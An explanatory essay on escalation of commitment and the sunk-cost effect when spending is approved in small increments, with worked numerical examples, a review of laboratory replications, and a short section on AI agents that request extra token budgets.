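# Escalation of commitment when resources are requested and approved in small steps

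## Sunk costs, escalation of commitment and requests made in parts

Escalation of commitment occurs when people put more money, time or effort into a course of action after bad results, beyond what its prospects justify. Psychologists, economists and management researchers have studied it since the 1970s. *When it comes to decisions, breaking up is hard to do* (Sleesman) gives the everyday example of an old car that breaks down again after an expensive repair. The owner has already put so much into the car that refusing the next repair feels wrong, so they pay again, even if the bill is more than the car is now worth.

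The first repair bill is a sunk cost, meaning money, time or effort already spent that no later decision can recover. The usual textbook example is a ticket. In *The Psychology of Sunk Cost*, Arkes and Blumer (1985) describe two friends with tickets to the same football game. One won his in a radio contest and the other paid $12. When a blizzard starts, the contest winner decides to stay at home, but his friend insists on going so as not to waste the $12. The $12 is gone whether he goes or not, and the snow is equally unpleasant for both. "Sunk cost effect" is Arkes and Blumer's name for people's greater tendency to continue with something once they have put money, effort or time into it.

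The sunk cost effect is only one possible cause of escalation. *Are Sunk Costs Fallacies?*, an essay sceptical of much of this literature, cites a 2012 meta-analysis by Sleesman, which pools the results of many earlier studies. The other possible causes the meta-analysis lists include a wish to protect one's image, lack of information, and conflicts of interest between an organisation and the people who decide for it. A manager whose career depends on a project, for example, may keep it going at the firm's expense without any error of reasoning.

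A construction firm has spent $1 million on an office block and needs another $500,000 to finish it. The remaining cost is the $500,000 the firm must still spend, excluding what it has already spent. The cumulative cost is the amount already spent plus the remaining cost, here $1.5 million. The site manager who asks the firm's board for the money is the requester, and the board, which can grant or refuse it, is the approver. If the board releases the $500,000 in five lots of $100,000, each lot is an increment. A homeowner who pays a builder in stages for a new kitchen is also an approver releasing money in increments.

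### When it makes sense to continue

The standard rule is to continue if the expected future benefit exceeds the remaining cost. Heath (1995) calls this marginal decision making and applies it to theatre-goers. On the night of the play, a ticket-holder should weigh the pleasure of the performance against the bother of dressing, travelling and giving up the evening. The price paid for the ticket is irrelevant, so people who paid full price should attend as often as people who got a discount.

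Suppose that the property market falls while the office block is half built, and the finished building will sell for only $1.2 million. The project will lose $300,000 overall, and the board would never have started it on those terms. But if a half-built block is worth nothing, the board should still finish, because spending another $500,000 will bring in $1.2 million. If the expected price drops to $400,000, the board should stop. The first $1 million is already spent in both cases and should not affect either decision.

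In this rule, "benefit" and "cost" both depend on the alternatives. If another developer offers $800,000 for the site as it stands, selling is better than finishing, which would leave only $700,000 after the remaining cost. If the sale is uncertain, the board has to weight the price by its probability. A one-in-four chance of $1.2 million is worth $300,000, which is too little to justify spending $500,000. The money could also go to another project. In its capital-planning principles for US federal agencies, the White House (2025) accordingly asks for a projected return at least as good as that of other available uses of public resources.

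Cost growth alone is therefore not evidence of escalation. If the board began with a budget of $900,000, the block ends up two-thirds over budget and loses money, but the board was still right to pay the last $500,000. Northcraft (1986) makes the general point that when a project has large costs at the start, small outlays near the end often bring large returns, even when those returns never repay the initial costs. Showing escalation requires knowing what the approver could reasonably have expected at each decision, and final accounts seldom contain that. The same overrun might come from a board that could not bear to write off its money, a site manager who gave a low figure to get the project started, or a run of correct decisions in a falling market.

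Projects that have already had more spent on them also tend to cost less to finish, which makes the bias hard to see from outside. *Are Sunk Costs Fallacies?* recounts a dispute about this in biology. Robert Trivers proposed in 1972 that parents favour the offspring in which they have invested more. Dawkins and Carlisle replied in 1976 that a parent with two young does well to favour the older one because it needs less further care, however much it has already had. An approver who favours nearly finished projects may likewise be responding sensibly to their lower remaining cost.

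However, past spending is evidence about how much a project will still cost, a point the essay takes from a 2007 paper by McAfee and colleagues. A project that has used up its budget without finishing gives evidence of how hard it is, and the estimate of the remaining cost should go up or down depending on the kind of project. McAfee and colleagues argue that the size of past spending is irrelevant to a rational decision only in the rather special case where the chance of success from the next round of investment stays exactly constant. An approver may therefore use past spending to estimate the remaining cost, but the standard rule still excludes treating it as a reason in itself to continue.

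### Where the idea came from

The organisational psychologist Barry Staw gave the subject its modern form, first in a University of Illinois working paper, Staw's *Knee-deep in the big muddy* (1974), and then in the journal article that most later work cites, Staw's *Knee-Deep in the Big Muddy* (1976). The title comes from a Pete Seeger song, and the background was the Vietnam War. Staw drew on a July 1965 memorandum in which George Ball, then under secretary of state, warned President Johnson that once American troops had suffered large casualties, the United States would find it almost impossible to turn back. The 1976 article reports a role-playing exercise with 240 business students and is the source of the responsibility effect, the finding that people invest more in a failing project if they chose it themselves. That finding is now in dispute. FORRT's *Knee-deep in the big muddy*, an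 entry in an online atlas of replications, lists two attempts to repeat it, one with a mixed outcome and one that failed.

*The Escalation of Commitment To a Course of Action* (Staw, 1981), a later review, is closer to the problem of requests made in parts. Staw observes that many of the hardest choices concern the fate of a whole course of action rather than an isolated choice. A person who has suffered a setback can often hope to recover the loss by committing more, so one commitment can lead to the next in a cycle.

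Economists came to sunk costs separately. When Richard Thaler was a graduate student collecting stories of odd economic behaviour, he and a friend got free tickets to a basketball game more than an hour's drive away, but a snowstorm kept them at home. The friend remarked that they would have gone if they had paid for the tickets. Thaler (2018) tells this story in his Nobel lecture, *From Cashews to Nudges*, and adds that sunk costs also seemed to him at the time the best explanation for America's continued involvement in Vietnam. He included the argument in *Toward a positive theory of consumer choice* (Thaler, 1980), the article in which, according to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2017), he first set out his programme of bringing psychology into economics. By the time Brockner (1992) was writing, psychologists and economists were applying the same idea to anything from a long wait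 for a bus to a war.

Staw and Thaler gave different causes, though. Staw attributed the behaviour largely to the person who had made the earlier decision and felt responsible for it. Thaler's explanation starts from the payment. Someone who buys a ticket at the expected price feels neither gain nor loss. When the snow comes, staying at home would turn the price into a loss, and going to the game avoids having to recognise it. Bringing in a new approver for later requests should help if the cause is personal responsibility, but if it is the unrecovered payment, a new approver who can see the same ledger might be just as reluctant to write it off.

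### One approval or ten

A company might want to replace its billing software at an estimated cost of $1 million. Its finance director could approve the whole sum at the start, or the project team could ask for $100,000 ten times.

With a single approval, the director sees the full price next to the full benefit and can compare the project with anything else that $1 million would buy. But nobody has to review the project again unless the money runs out and someone has to request more.

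With ten approvals, the director receives each request as $100,000 for the next piece of work. At the fourth request, the director should, under the standard rule, compare the benefit still to come with the remaining cost, which is $700,000 if the first estimate holds. The director may instead make an easier comparison, setting the $100,000 against the value of the finished system, which makes almost any request look like a bargain, or against the $300,000 already spent, which makes it look modest. Thaler notes that the difference between $10 and $20 seems larger than the difference between $1,010 and $1,020. If the same holds for project budgets, the tenth increment will feel smaller than the first, though both are $100,000.

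Somebody also has to keep the running total. The project team knows it, or could, but the director has to add up the earlier approvals, and if three directors have signed in turn, perhaps none of them has done so. The remaining cost is harder to know because it is always an estimate, usually made by the people who want the money. *Budget Issues*, a 2001 report by GAO, the audit agency of the US Congress, favours funding capital assets in full at the outset for a related reason. Approving the first part of a ship or a laboratory implies a commitment to the rest, and full funding makes legislators more likely to recognise that commitment when they make it.

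Some requesters understand this well. Arkes and Blumer quote a nuclear industry executive who said the industry would beat its opponents by starting construction on new plants before the anti-nuclear movement noticed. The executive said that by the time anyone challenged the licence, there would be "a million tons of steel and concrete in the ground", and no sane person would stop the work.

Incremental approval can still be a good idea, because it gives the approver chances to stop that a single approval does not. The White House principles make phased, successive segments the normal way to buy capital assets, with exceptions for cases such as significant economies of scale. Whether increments are suitable depends largely on what each one is worth if no other follows. GAO accepts incremental funding for high-technology projects that resemble research, since each part can yield useful knowledge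 even if the money then stops. A bridge that is nine-tenths built, by contrast, is useless. It is an empirical question whether approvers use the extra chances to stop, or whether each approval makes the next one easier to give.

### AI units that ask for more

An AI agent is a program in which a language model works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a search engine or a code editor. An AI unit is an agent or group of agents that does a defined job in an organisation and draws on the organisation's resources. One example is a set of agents that tests and repairs a company's software. An AI unit draws most directly on computing, which suppliers commonly measure and bill in tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes. Anthropic's *Task budgets*, part of the documentation for its Claude models, describes an advisory token allowance for a whole task, with a running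 countdown that the model receives as it works.

Requests for more are already an ordinary feature of such software. Attocode's *Budget & Economics System* documents an open-source coding agent that can request an extension when its budget is nearly gone and its task is unfinished. In the example, the agent asks for 200,000 more tokens to complete the test suite. A box opens on the user's screen. Pressing Y adds the tokens, pressing N makes the agent wrap up, and if the user does nothing for 60 seconds the request is denied. By default, the agent can have up to three extensions in a session, at least 120 seconds apart. The user is in much the same position as the finance director with the fourth request, because the example request gives an amount and a reason but no estimate of how much the work will need after these 200,000 tokens.

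Here the software keeps the running total, and can do so more strictly than most committees. *Concordat* (2026) describes a framework in which an agent that passes work to a second agent must give up part of its own allowance, so that the two cannot spend the same tokens twice. This safeguard depends on correct code. An early version accepted negative amounts, which let an agent increase its allowance by passing on work, until the developers fixed the error.

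The approver may also be an AI. In Ramp Labs' *Coding agents ignore their own budgets*, an undated study from a company with a commercial interest in controlling spending, a coding agent stops after using 50,000 tokens. In one arrangement, a separate language model then decides whether it may continue. The researchers had first given the agent a tool for requesting more budget at any time, but it never used the tool in over 5,000 turns. An AI agent may therefore make requests in steps simply because its designers set a limit at which it has to stop and ask.

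As for estimates, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *BAGEN*, define an agent's remaining cost after step k as

R_k = C_T − C_k,

where C_k is what the agent has spent up to that step and C_T is the total when the task ends. Nobody knows C_T until then, so the agent has to guess. Lin and colleagues tested five models in four task environments, and in all twenty combinations the models underestimated the remaining cost more often than they overestimated it. Some of the difficulty lies in the work itself: Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *DigDig* (2026) reports that the cost of running the same agent on the same task varied by up to 30 times. Low estimates of this kind could produce a long series of requests for "a little more" even if the approver had no bias at all.

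### Three questions

A clean test of whether past approvals bias later ones requires two groups of approvers who face the same remaining cost and expected benefit, and differ only in whether they have approved spending before.

To test whether splitting a request strengthens the bias, researchers have to vary the number of requests while keeping the project and the total amount fixed. Records of real projects are hard to use for this because organisations choose which projects to fund in parts. If they choose mainly uncertain, research-like work, as GAO recommends, those projects will differ from the others before any funding is approved.

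An AI unit can request resources far more often than a project team can, and a person who has to answer many small requests may suffer approval fatigue, giving each request less attention as the number grows. A language model acting as approver has no career to protect and has never spent its own money. But it learned from text written by people, and may have picked up their reluctance to write off a loss. Only tests on the models can settle whether it did.

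## Why a series of justified approvals can add up to a loss

A hospital wants a new records system that will be worth $100,000 if finished and nothing if left unfinished. The work will cost $200,000, in five increments of $40,000, so the hospital should never begin. But nobody at the hospital knows the true cost. At each request, the project team estimates the remaining cost, including the $40,000 it is asking for, and the approver compares that estimate with the $100,000 the finished system will be worth.

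| Request | Already spent | Stated remaining cost | True remaining cost | Right decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 80 | 200 | Refuse |
| 2 | 40 | 75 | 160 | Refuse |
| 3 | 80 | 70 | 120 | Refuse |
| 4 | 120 | 60 | 80 | Approve |
| 5 | 160 | 40 | 40 | Approve |

Every stated remaining cost is below the benefit of 100, so an approver who trusts the team's estimates grants all five requests. The hospital pays 200 for something worth 100 and loses 100, even though the approver follows the standard rule each time and gives no weight to past spending. The project also seems to improve as it goes on, because the gap between the benefit and the stated remaining cost widens from 20 at the first request to 60 at the last.

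An approver who knew the true remaining costs would refuse the first three requests. At the third request, the hospital would lose 80 in total by stopping and 100 by finishing. By the fourth, it has spent 120, so it would lose 120 by stopping but still only 100 by finishing. An auditor who blames the fifth approval for the overrun is therefore blaming the wrong decision.

Northcraft and Wolf (1984), in *Dollars, Sense, and Sunk Costs*, built a model around this change over a project's life. They use an accounting measure, the time-adjusted rate of return, to calculate the expected return on a project's future costs alone. Ignoring timing, the return on the money the hospital has yet to spend is -50% at the first request, -17% at the third and 25% at the fourth.

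A single approval based on the same estimate would not have prevented the hospital's loss. The team would have asked for 80, spent it, and come back needing another 120, which is the same position as at the third request. Paying in increments gave the approver one more decision, after the first 40, when stopping would have limited the loss to 40. The harm came from the low estimates and from an approver who accepted each one without question.

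### What the stated costs reveal

After the hospital has spent 40, the stated remaining cost falls from 80 to 75. If the first estimate had been right, it would have fallen to 40. The first payment may have covered only 5 worth of the planned work, in which case the remaining 75 would take another fifteen payments of 40, or 600. Or the team may have found 35 of extra work that will not recur, in which case 75 is correct. The actual remaining cost is 160, which is between these two figures.

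The approver only needs to know whether the true remaining cost is above 100. One rough check uses the cumulative cost on the team's own figures, which goes from 80 to 115, 150, 180 and 200 over the five requests. At the second request it has risen by 44%. If the new estimate of 75 is too low by the same proportion, the remaining cost is about 108, so the approver should refuse. At the third request the cumulative cost is 88% above the first estimate, and the same correction raises the estimate of 70 to 131, so the approver should refuse again.

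At the fourth request, however, the correction raises 60 to 135, when the true figure is 80. An approver who first became suspicious at this point would cancel a project worth finishing, and the hospital would lose 20. A record of low estimates is good evidence that the next estimate is also low, but poor evidence of how low. This record is more useful early on, when there is more to save and the true remaining cost is further from the benefit.

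At the second request, the warning sign is that the total cost has risen from 80 to 115. The new total exceeds the benefit of 100, but that is no reason to stop, because 40 has already been spent and the remaining 75 is less than the benefit.

### Adding a biased approver

Now suppose that the approver knows the true remaining cost but lets past spending count in the project's favour. The approver continues if

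100 + λS ≥ R,

where S is past spending, R is the true remaining cost and λ (lambda) is the weight the approver gives to past spending. With λ = 0 this is the standard rule. With λ = 1, each dollar already spent counts as much as a dollar of future benefit.

The first request fails whatever the value of λ, because S is zero and 100 is less than 200. A bias towards past spending therefore cannot start this project. The second request passes if 100 + 40λ is at least 160, which requires a λ of at least 1.5. The third passes if 100 + 80λ is at least 120, which requires a λ of at least 0.25. The fourth and fifth pass even with no bias.

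Since S and R always add up to 200 here, the condition can also take the form

S ≥ 100 / (1 + λ),

where the 100 on top is the project's overall loss. An approver with λ = 1 cannot stop once the hospital has spent 50, and an unbiased approver should not stop once it has spent 100. Past spending makes continuation more likely in two ways, by adding to λS and by bringing R down, and only the first is a bias.

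The hospital loses the most when low estimates and bias combine. If the team's low estimates get the first two requests approved and the approver learns the true figures at the third, a λ of only 0.25 is enough to make the approver continue. The hospital then loses 100 instead of 80, so the bias accounts for 20 of the loss and the estimates for the other 80. If the approver learns the true figures at the second request, continuing costs the hospital an extra 60, but only a strongly biased approver would continue.

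*The Sunk-Cost Fallacy in Penny Auctions* models the same pattern in auctions where bidders pay a fee for every bid, whether or not they win. It extends the standard theory to bidders who value winning more the more they have already spent on bids. These bidders should bid as the standard theory predicts at the start, then depart further from it as the auction goes on.

The value of λ need not be positive. People who keep a mental budget, a limit on what they will spend for a given purpose, may count past spending against the next request.

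### Where the weight on past spending could come from

The formula does not explain why anyone would give weight to money already spent. In Staw's account, approvers do so to justify their earlier decisions. Refusing more money to a project they approved would mean admitting a mistake, and approving it again postpones that admission. A new approver should therefore have a λ close to zero, though the laboratory evidence on replacing the approver is mixed. Splitting a request should strengthen the effect, because an approver considering the fourth request has three earlier decisions to defend.

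Whyte argued in 1986 that much of the same behaviour can occur without any wish to justify oneself. He relied on prospect theory, Kahneman and Tversky's 1979 description of how people choose between risky options. In this theory, people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, and each additional dollar of loss hurts less than the one before. That makes them willing to gamble when every option is a loss.

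Suppose the hospital has spent 80, and the approver sees a 35% chance that the next 40 will finish the system, which would be worth 100, and a 65% chance that it will achieve nothing. The payment costs 40 and brings in 35 on average, so the approver should refuse. But an approver who still counts losses from the start of the project sees a certain loss of 80 from refusing, and a 35% chance of losing 20 and a 65% chance of losing 120 from paying. If the pain of a loss grows with its square root, a simple stand-in for the theory's curve, the pain is 8.94 for refusing and 8.69 on average for paying, so the approver pays. A newcomer who counts only from this decision would see a 35% chance of gaining 60 and a 65% chance of losing 40, and would refuse.

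Arkes and Blumer, quoted in *Are Sunk Costs Fallacies?*, add that people dislike a certain loss more than their attitude to uncertain losses would suggest, so a long shot looks attractive by comparison. An experimental study, *Why choose wisely if you have already paid?*, also supports the idea of a shifted reference point. It compared psychological models and found that only those with such a shift could predict the choices of people who had already paid, some of whom picked plainly inferior options.

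Unlike the λ formula, prospect theory explains continuing only if the approver sees some chance of avoiding the loss. If the approver at the third request knows that finishing means a loss of 100 and stopping means a loss of 80, there is no gamble to take, and the theory gives no reason to go on. The approver sees such a chance when the requester's estimates leave some possibility of breaking even.

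*Mnemonomics* (2011) proposes that sunk-cost bias makes up for poor memory. An investor who no longer remembers why a project seemed worthwhile can still see how much has gone into it, and may reason that nobody would have spent so much without a good forecast. This inference is sensible if the first forecast was sound, but it would mislead at the hospital, because the first approval there rested on a figure of 80. A newcomer who never saw the forecast might make the same inference, so replacing the approver would not help.

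### Managers with reputations and contractors with leverage

Continuing with a bad project can also be profitable for the person who decides. Kanodia, Bushman and Dickhaut (1989), in *Escalation Errors and the Sunk Cost Effect*, show this with a manager who ignores past spending. The manager chooses between two projects, only one of which suits the conditions. Some managers know at the start which one it is, and the rest find out partway through. Switching then costs money but is worth it. Future employers can see which projects the manager chose and how they turned out, but not what the manager knew or when.

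Employers therefore infer from a switch that the manager found out late, which untalented managers do more often. Suppose employers think a manager is equally likely to be talented or untalented, and that talented managers miss the early signs 20% of the time and untalented ones 60%. After a switch, the probability that the manager is talented drops from 50% to 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.6), or 25%, and the wage employers will offer drops with it.

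The manager weighs the gain from switching now against the expected loss of future wages, and keeps the worse project if the wage loss is greater. In a middle range, managers switch only some of the time. The more reliably managers with bad projects switch, the more highly employers think of those who don't, and the more a manager loses in future wages by switching.

Kanodia and colleagues find that the error disappears if employers see the same information as the manager, because they then learn nothing new from a switch. It also disappears when employers are already almost sure how talented the manager is. *The Role of Information Asymmetry in Escalation Phenomena* (Berg, Dickhaut and Kanodia, 2009) reports experiments in which private information also played a key role in determining when escalation occurred.

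The 1989 paper ends with a sketch of a project that has many stages. The later a manager discovers the problem, the worse it reflects on the manager's talent, so managers will admit problems they discover early and hide those they discover late. Because sunk costs are also higher at later stages, an observer would see managers persist after spending a lot and switch after spending little, and could easily conclude that the spending caused them to persist. Something similar may hold for an approver who answers to a board, since each approval adds another decision that a later refusal would call into question. The formal model doesn't quite cover this case, because its manager is self-employed and pays for the bad project personally, but its logic extends to firms that cannot promise to ignore what they learn about their staff.

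Lewis (1986), in *Reputation and Contractual Performance in Long-Term Projects*, argues that systematic cost overruns arise because neither the sponsor nor the contractor can make a believable promise about future conduct. The sponsor bases further funding on performance so far, so contractors tend to work hard at the start to hold costs down, which makes the sponsor more likely to continue.

The hospital's figures show why this effort might fade. From the fourth request on, the hospital gains by finishing if the remaining cost is below 100. The true remaining cost at the fourth request is 80, so a contractor could let it rise by almost 20 before the hospital would want to stop. At the fifth request, the contractor could let it rise by almost 60. The threat to cancel weakens as the work nears completion. The sponsor in Lewis's model understands the contractor's motives and allows for them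 when interpreting the early costs, so overruns can occur even if nobody is biased or fooled.

### When past spending is a good reason

*Do Sunk Costs Matter?* (McAfee, Mialon and Mialon, 2010) gives several reasons for letting past spending affect a decision. One is that past spending is evidence about the remaining cost. Two cases show how that evidence can favor either continuing or stopping.

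Suppose that a missing document is equally likely to be in any of five rooms and each payment covers the search of one room. The chance of finding it with the next payment is 1 in 5 at first, then 1 in 4, then 1 in 3. Now suppose that a chemist is trying a method that has an even chance of being workable and, if it is workable, an even chance of succeeding with each payment. The chance of success with the next payment is 1 in 4 at first, 1 in 6 after one failure and 1 in 10 after two. The same unsuccessful spending therefore strengthens the case for another payment in the first example and weakens it in the second. In games of pure chance it does neither, because, as Garland, Sandefur and Rogers (1990) point out, past losses have no connection with future returns.

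The other reasons are reputation and limits on money and time. An earlier version of the paper, which *Are Sunk Costs Fallacies?* quotes, explains that people with little time left have less opportunity to recoup the cost of trying a new project, so they may do better to stay with what they have. The same passage notes that a large loss can be a sign that returns vary widely. Wide variation is valuable to an investor who can stop if things go badly and continue if they go well.

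A positive λ in an approver's decisions is therefore not enough to show a bias. Camerer and Weber (1998), in *The Econometrics and Behavioral Economics of Escalation of Commitment*, emphasise explanations of escalation that allow for rational behaviour by firms and individuals.

### The case for paying in stages, and the option nobody uses

The strongest economic argument for funding in increments comes from real options theory. A financial option gives its owner the right, but not the obligation, to buy or sell something later at a price fixed now. *Real Options Analysis* credits Stewart Myers with coining the term "real options" in 1977 for applying option-pricing theory to investments outside the financial markets, such as multi-stage research programmes. The first payment on such a programme buys the right to make the next one, and the investor learns something before deciding whether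 to make it.

Suppose a research project costs 200, paid in five installments of 40, and has a method with an even chance of working. The project is worth 300 if the method works, and the first payment is enough to find out. If the approver had to commit the full 200 at the start, the expected return would be 150, so the approver should refuse. Paying in stages loses 40 if the method fails and gains 100 if it works, for an average gain of 30. Being able to stop after the first payment turns an expected loss of 50 into an expected gain of 30.

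Adner and Levinthal (2004), in *What Is Not a Real Option*, accept this logic and object to the way firms apply it. The flexibility, they write, comes from the possibility of abandoning the project, and replacing one large payment with several small ones does not create it. In the research project, let q be the probability that the approver really does stop after bad news. The expected value is then

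80q − 50.

An approver who always stops after a bad result can expect a gain of 30, while one who never stops can expect a loss of 50, the same as under a single commitment. Paying in stages is worthwhile only if q, the chance of stopping after a bad result, is above 0.625, so an approver who stops after half of the bad results would do better never to start.

Adner and Levinthal give several reasons why q may be low. The owner of a share option can look up its value at any time but cannot influence it, and the option has an expiry date. A project usually has no market price or expiry date, and the people working on it can always try to improve it. It is also impossible to prove that a project has failed. If the team misses a milestone, it can reply that it would succeed with more time and money, or that the work has turned out to be useful for something else.

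Position in the organisation also matters. An executive with twenty projects can lose one without much trouble, but ending that project may damage its manager's career. At one high-technology firm that Adner and Levinthal spoke to, managers had a "death row" of projects that the firm had formally marked for termination but that kept getting reprieves.

An approver can also have sound reasons not to stop. Adner (2007), in *Real Options and Resource Reallocation Processes*, describes "rational escalation" in the presence of sunk costs, which occurs when the reasoning behind a firm's first allocation does not match the conditions in which it later reallocates resources. The hospital's fourth request fits that description, because it was a sensible use of 80 even though spending 200 in total was foolish. O'Brien and Folta (2009), in *Sunk costs, uncertainty and market exit*, found that uncertainty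 discourages firms from leaving an industry, but only where entering and leaving involve large sunk costs. Such firms have good reason to wait when the future is uncertain, because coming back would be expensive.

As a remedy, Adner and Levinthal propose committing to milestones, deadlines and an intended market before the first payment. But a team held to its original plan may have to throw away something valuable that it found by accident. They therefore think the options approach suits well-specified investments, such as a factory abroad, better than open-ended work on new technology. This is in tension with GAO's preference for using incremental funding on projects that resemble research, because those are the projects on which it is hardest to decide when to stop.

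McGrath, Ferrier and Mendelow (2004), in *Real options as engines of choice and heterogeneity*, opposed this narrowing. They hold that an option has value whenever there are future choices and a prospect of proprietary access to the results, and that tighter limits are inconsistent with the theory. Adner and Levinthal (2004), in *Real options and real tradeoffs*, replied that their critics were treating abandonment as a simple matter of implementation. The arithmetic above supports Adner and Levinthal, at least for staged funding, because a choice that the approver will never make adds nothing to a project's value. They also offer a testable prediction that firms that really use options should abandon more projects than other firms do, and abandon them earlier.

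The explanations lead to different predictions about what happens when an organisation changes its procedure. Most of the predictions below are inferred from the explanations and still need testing.

| Explanation | If the request is split | If a new approver takes over | If the approver sees the cumulative cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low estimates, unbiased approver | More chances to notice a slipping estimate, but no more refusals unless someone compares the figures | No change, or worse if the old estimates get lost | More refusals, as the total climbs from 80 to 115 and 150 |
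| Self-justification | More continuation, as each approval is another decision to defend | Much less continuation | No help, and perhaps more continuation, as the mistake looks bigger |
| Prospect theory | More continuation after the first payment, while there is hope of breaking even | Less continuation, but only if the newcomer counts from zero | More continuation, as the loss is in plain view |
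| Poor memory (*Mnemonomics*) | More continuation as the first forecast fades from memory | No improvement, as the newcomer never knew the forecast | More continuation, if high spending looks like a sign of a good forecast |
| Managers' reputations (Kanodia and colleagues) | Easier refusals early, harder ones late | Less continuation, as the newcomer has no late discovery to hide | No change, unless outsiders also learn when the bad news arrived |
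| Contractors' incentives (Lewis) | Tight cost control early, looser control near completion | No change | No change, as the remaining cost decides |
| Informative past spending (McAfee and colleagues) | Depends on what each payment reveals | No change, if the newcomer has the same information | Better decisions, with either more refusals or fewer |
| Unused option to stop (Adner and Levinthal) | More stopping only where the firm fixed its criteria in advance | More stopping if the newcomer oversees many projects | Little change without an agreed stopping point |

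## Laboratory tests of people who have already spent

An approver may be slow to stop a project because a lot of money has gone into it, or because they chose it. In most organisations the two reasons occur together, since the person who approved the start has usually also approved the later spending. Experimenters can separate them by giving two groups the same project but changing one fact about its history for one group.

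Staw varied who had made the first investment, while Arkes and Blumer varied how much someone had already spent. Researchers often treat both results as evidence of the same bias, but either effect could exist without the other.

### Staw's investment exercise

The 240 business students in Staw's exercise played an executive at a company with falling income. The company had $10 million to invest in one of two divisions, consumer products or industrial products. Some students chose the division themselves, and others read that someone else had chosen it. All of them then saw five years of results. Some saw that the chosen division had begun to make a profit while its rival still lost money, and the rest saw the reverse. The students then divided $20 million between the two divisions as they liked.

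Students who had chosen a division themselves and then seen it fail gave that division the most money. They gave far more than students who saw the same failure but had not made the choice, a difference called the responsibility effect.

All the students faced the same $10 million of past spending, so the results don't show whether a larger or smaller sum would have changed their decisions. The students also had to spend the whole $20 million. Whatever they withheld from the failing division went to the successful one, whereas an approver can usually keep the money. And because the exercise gave no remaining cost, no split was correct. A student might reasonably have thought that the failing division needed the money more. The only sign of bias is the difference between students who had made the first choice and those who had not, and it is a sign of bias only if the two groups were otherwise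 alike.

Schulz-Hardt, Thurow-Kröning and Frey (2009), in *Preference-based escalation*, argue that people who choose an option usually prefer it, whereas people who learn of someone else's choice are a mixture of those who agree with it and those who don't. Suppose that students who prefer a division give it $12 million even after bad results, and students who prefer its rival give it $6 million. If all the students who chose the division prefer it, and half of those told of someone else's choice do, the first group will give $12 million on average and the second $9 million. The $3 million gap comes entirely from what the students thought of the two divisions, though it could be mistaken for self-justification.

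If this is right, an organisation that brings in a new approver should find out what that person thinks of the project. A successor who would have made the same choice will probably be as reluctant to drop it as the original approver. This could easily happen when a deputy replaces a like-minded manager.

### Attempts to repeat the result

In *Individual Differences and the Escalation of Commitment Paradigm*, Singer and Singer (1986) used only the condition in which Staw's students had invested most, where the participant's own choice turns out badly. They observed no escalation. Participants who tend to attribute events to outside forces cut their funding of the failing division, while those who tend to credit their own actions gave similar amounts to both divisions. Because no group had inherited the decision from someone else, Singer and Singer could not measure the effect of responsibility.

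Ten years later, a test on 257 undergraduates gave Staw more support. *Psychological antecedents of escalation behavior* (1996) reports that responsibility and bad results both contributed to escalation, although people also escalated without them. Other tests have had conflicting results. Białek, Węgrzyn and Meyers, in the Economics and Business Review (2021), cite one that found escalation in simulated management decisions, one that found none in a marketing exercise, and one that found it among German but not Chinese participants.

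Białek and colleagues then replicated the experiment themselves with Staw's text translated into Polish. They recruited 425 people and dropped those who finished suspiciously fast or slowly, which left 365. Participants gave more money to a previously chosen division if it had done well (p = 0.018), the opposite of escalation. Making the first choice themselves had no detectable effect (p = 0.828), and neither did the combination of their own choice and a bad result (p = 0.704). People who were good with numbers, or who tended to check their first intuitions, behaved much like everyone else.

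Only 40 people split the money evenly, and the results were nearly the same without them. So it's unlikely that bored participants hid a real effect by choosing an even split to finish quickly.

One reason not to treat this as a refutation is the sample size. The researchers calculated that they had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.26 standard deviations between two groups, where a standard deviation measures how widely individual answers spread around the average. But the responsibility effect depends on the difference, among people who saw bad results, between those who had made the choice and those who had not. With about 90 people in each of those groups, the study had an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it was roughly 0.4 standard deviations or more. The replication is therefore better evidence against a large effect than against a small one.

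The other reason is that the replication did not ask the students who made the first choice to write a short justification of it, as Staw had. Białek and colleagues left this step out because they thought that writing about a choice also helps people remember the details, which could affect the result by itself. But if self-justification is the cause, writing a defence should strengthen it. Approvers in organisations often have to record their reasons, so Staw's procedure may be closer to their situation than the replication's.

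*Escalating commitment to a failing course of action* (Martens and Orzen, 2021) retested the idea with the standard methods of experimental economics. The experiment varied whether people were responsible for the first investment, whether the news about it was good or bad, and whether the news meant a financial gain or a loss. Participants' reactions to bad news depended on whether it meant a loss and whether they had been responsible for the investment. A project can fall short of the approver's hopes without making a loss, so an effect that depends on an actual loss would be absent from many reviews of disappointing projects.

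The most recent attempt, *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (*Personality and Social Psychology Bulletin*, June 2025), was preregistered, meaning that the researchers recorded their plans before collecting data. It found partial support for Staw.

One proposed mechanism has less support than the effect itself. A widely cited 1987 study suggested that people responsible for a failing investment look for information that favours it. Schultze and Schulz-Hardt (2012) tested this in three experiments, including a direct replication with many more participants. People responsible for the failure did not differ from others in the information they looked for.

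These tests suggest that responsibility increases investment under some conditions, but less reliably than Staw's first result implied. The failures to find this effect are hard to attribute to careless participants, since Białek's participants did respond to how well the divisions had performed.

### Changing the amount already spent

Arkes and Blumer also tested the effect of past spending outside the laboratory, in a field experiment at a university theatre. They randomly assigned season-ticket buyers to pay either the full price or one of two reduced prices. Those who paid the full price went to more plays in the first half of the season, though all the tickets covered the same performances. The difference had largely disappeared by the second half.

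In another of their studies, participants imagined running an aviation company that was developing a plane invisible to radar. The project was 90% complete when a competitor began selling a better plane. Most participants said they would spend the last 10% of the budget to finish. Other participants imagined that their company had not yet begun developing such a plane, and most of them refused to spend the same sum on it.

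The theatre experiment isolates the effect of past spending better than the plane study does, because only the price differed between its groups. In the plane study, the company that had spent more was also closer to having a plane. A participant could reasonably expect the last 10% of the budget to finish a nearly completed plane, but doubt that the same sum would produce one from nothing. The result may also reflect a completion effect, a greater willingness to fund projects because they are nearly finished.

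The theatre-goers and the aviation company also faced different kinds of decision. The theatre-goers only had to use tickets they had already paid for, while the company had to put in more money before it got anything. In *On the sunk-cost effect in economic decision-making*, Roth, Robbert and Straus (2014) pooled studies published between 1976 and 2013 separately for each kind of decision. They included only studies that had deliberately varied the amount of money already spent, so their averages provide little evidence about responsibility.

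| Decision | Samples | Average effect (d) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether to use something already paid for | 38 | 0.58 | 0.36 to 0.80 |
| Whether to put more money into a project | 62 | 0.44 | 0.27 to 0.62 |
| Both kinds together | 100 | 0.50 | 0.36 to 0.63 |

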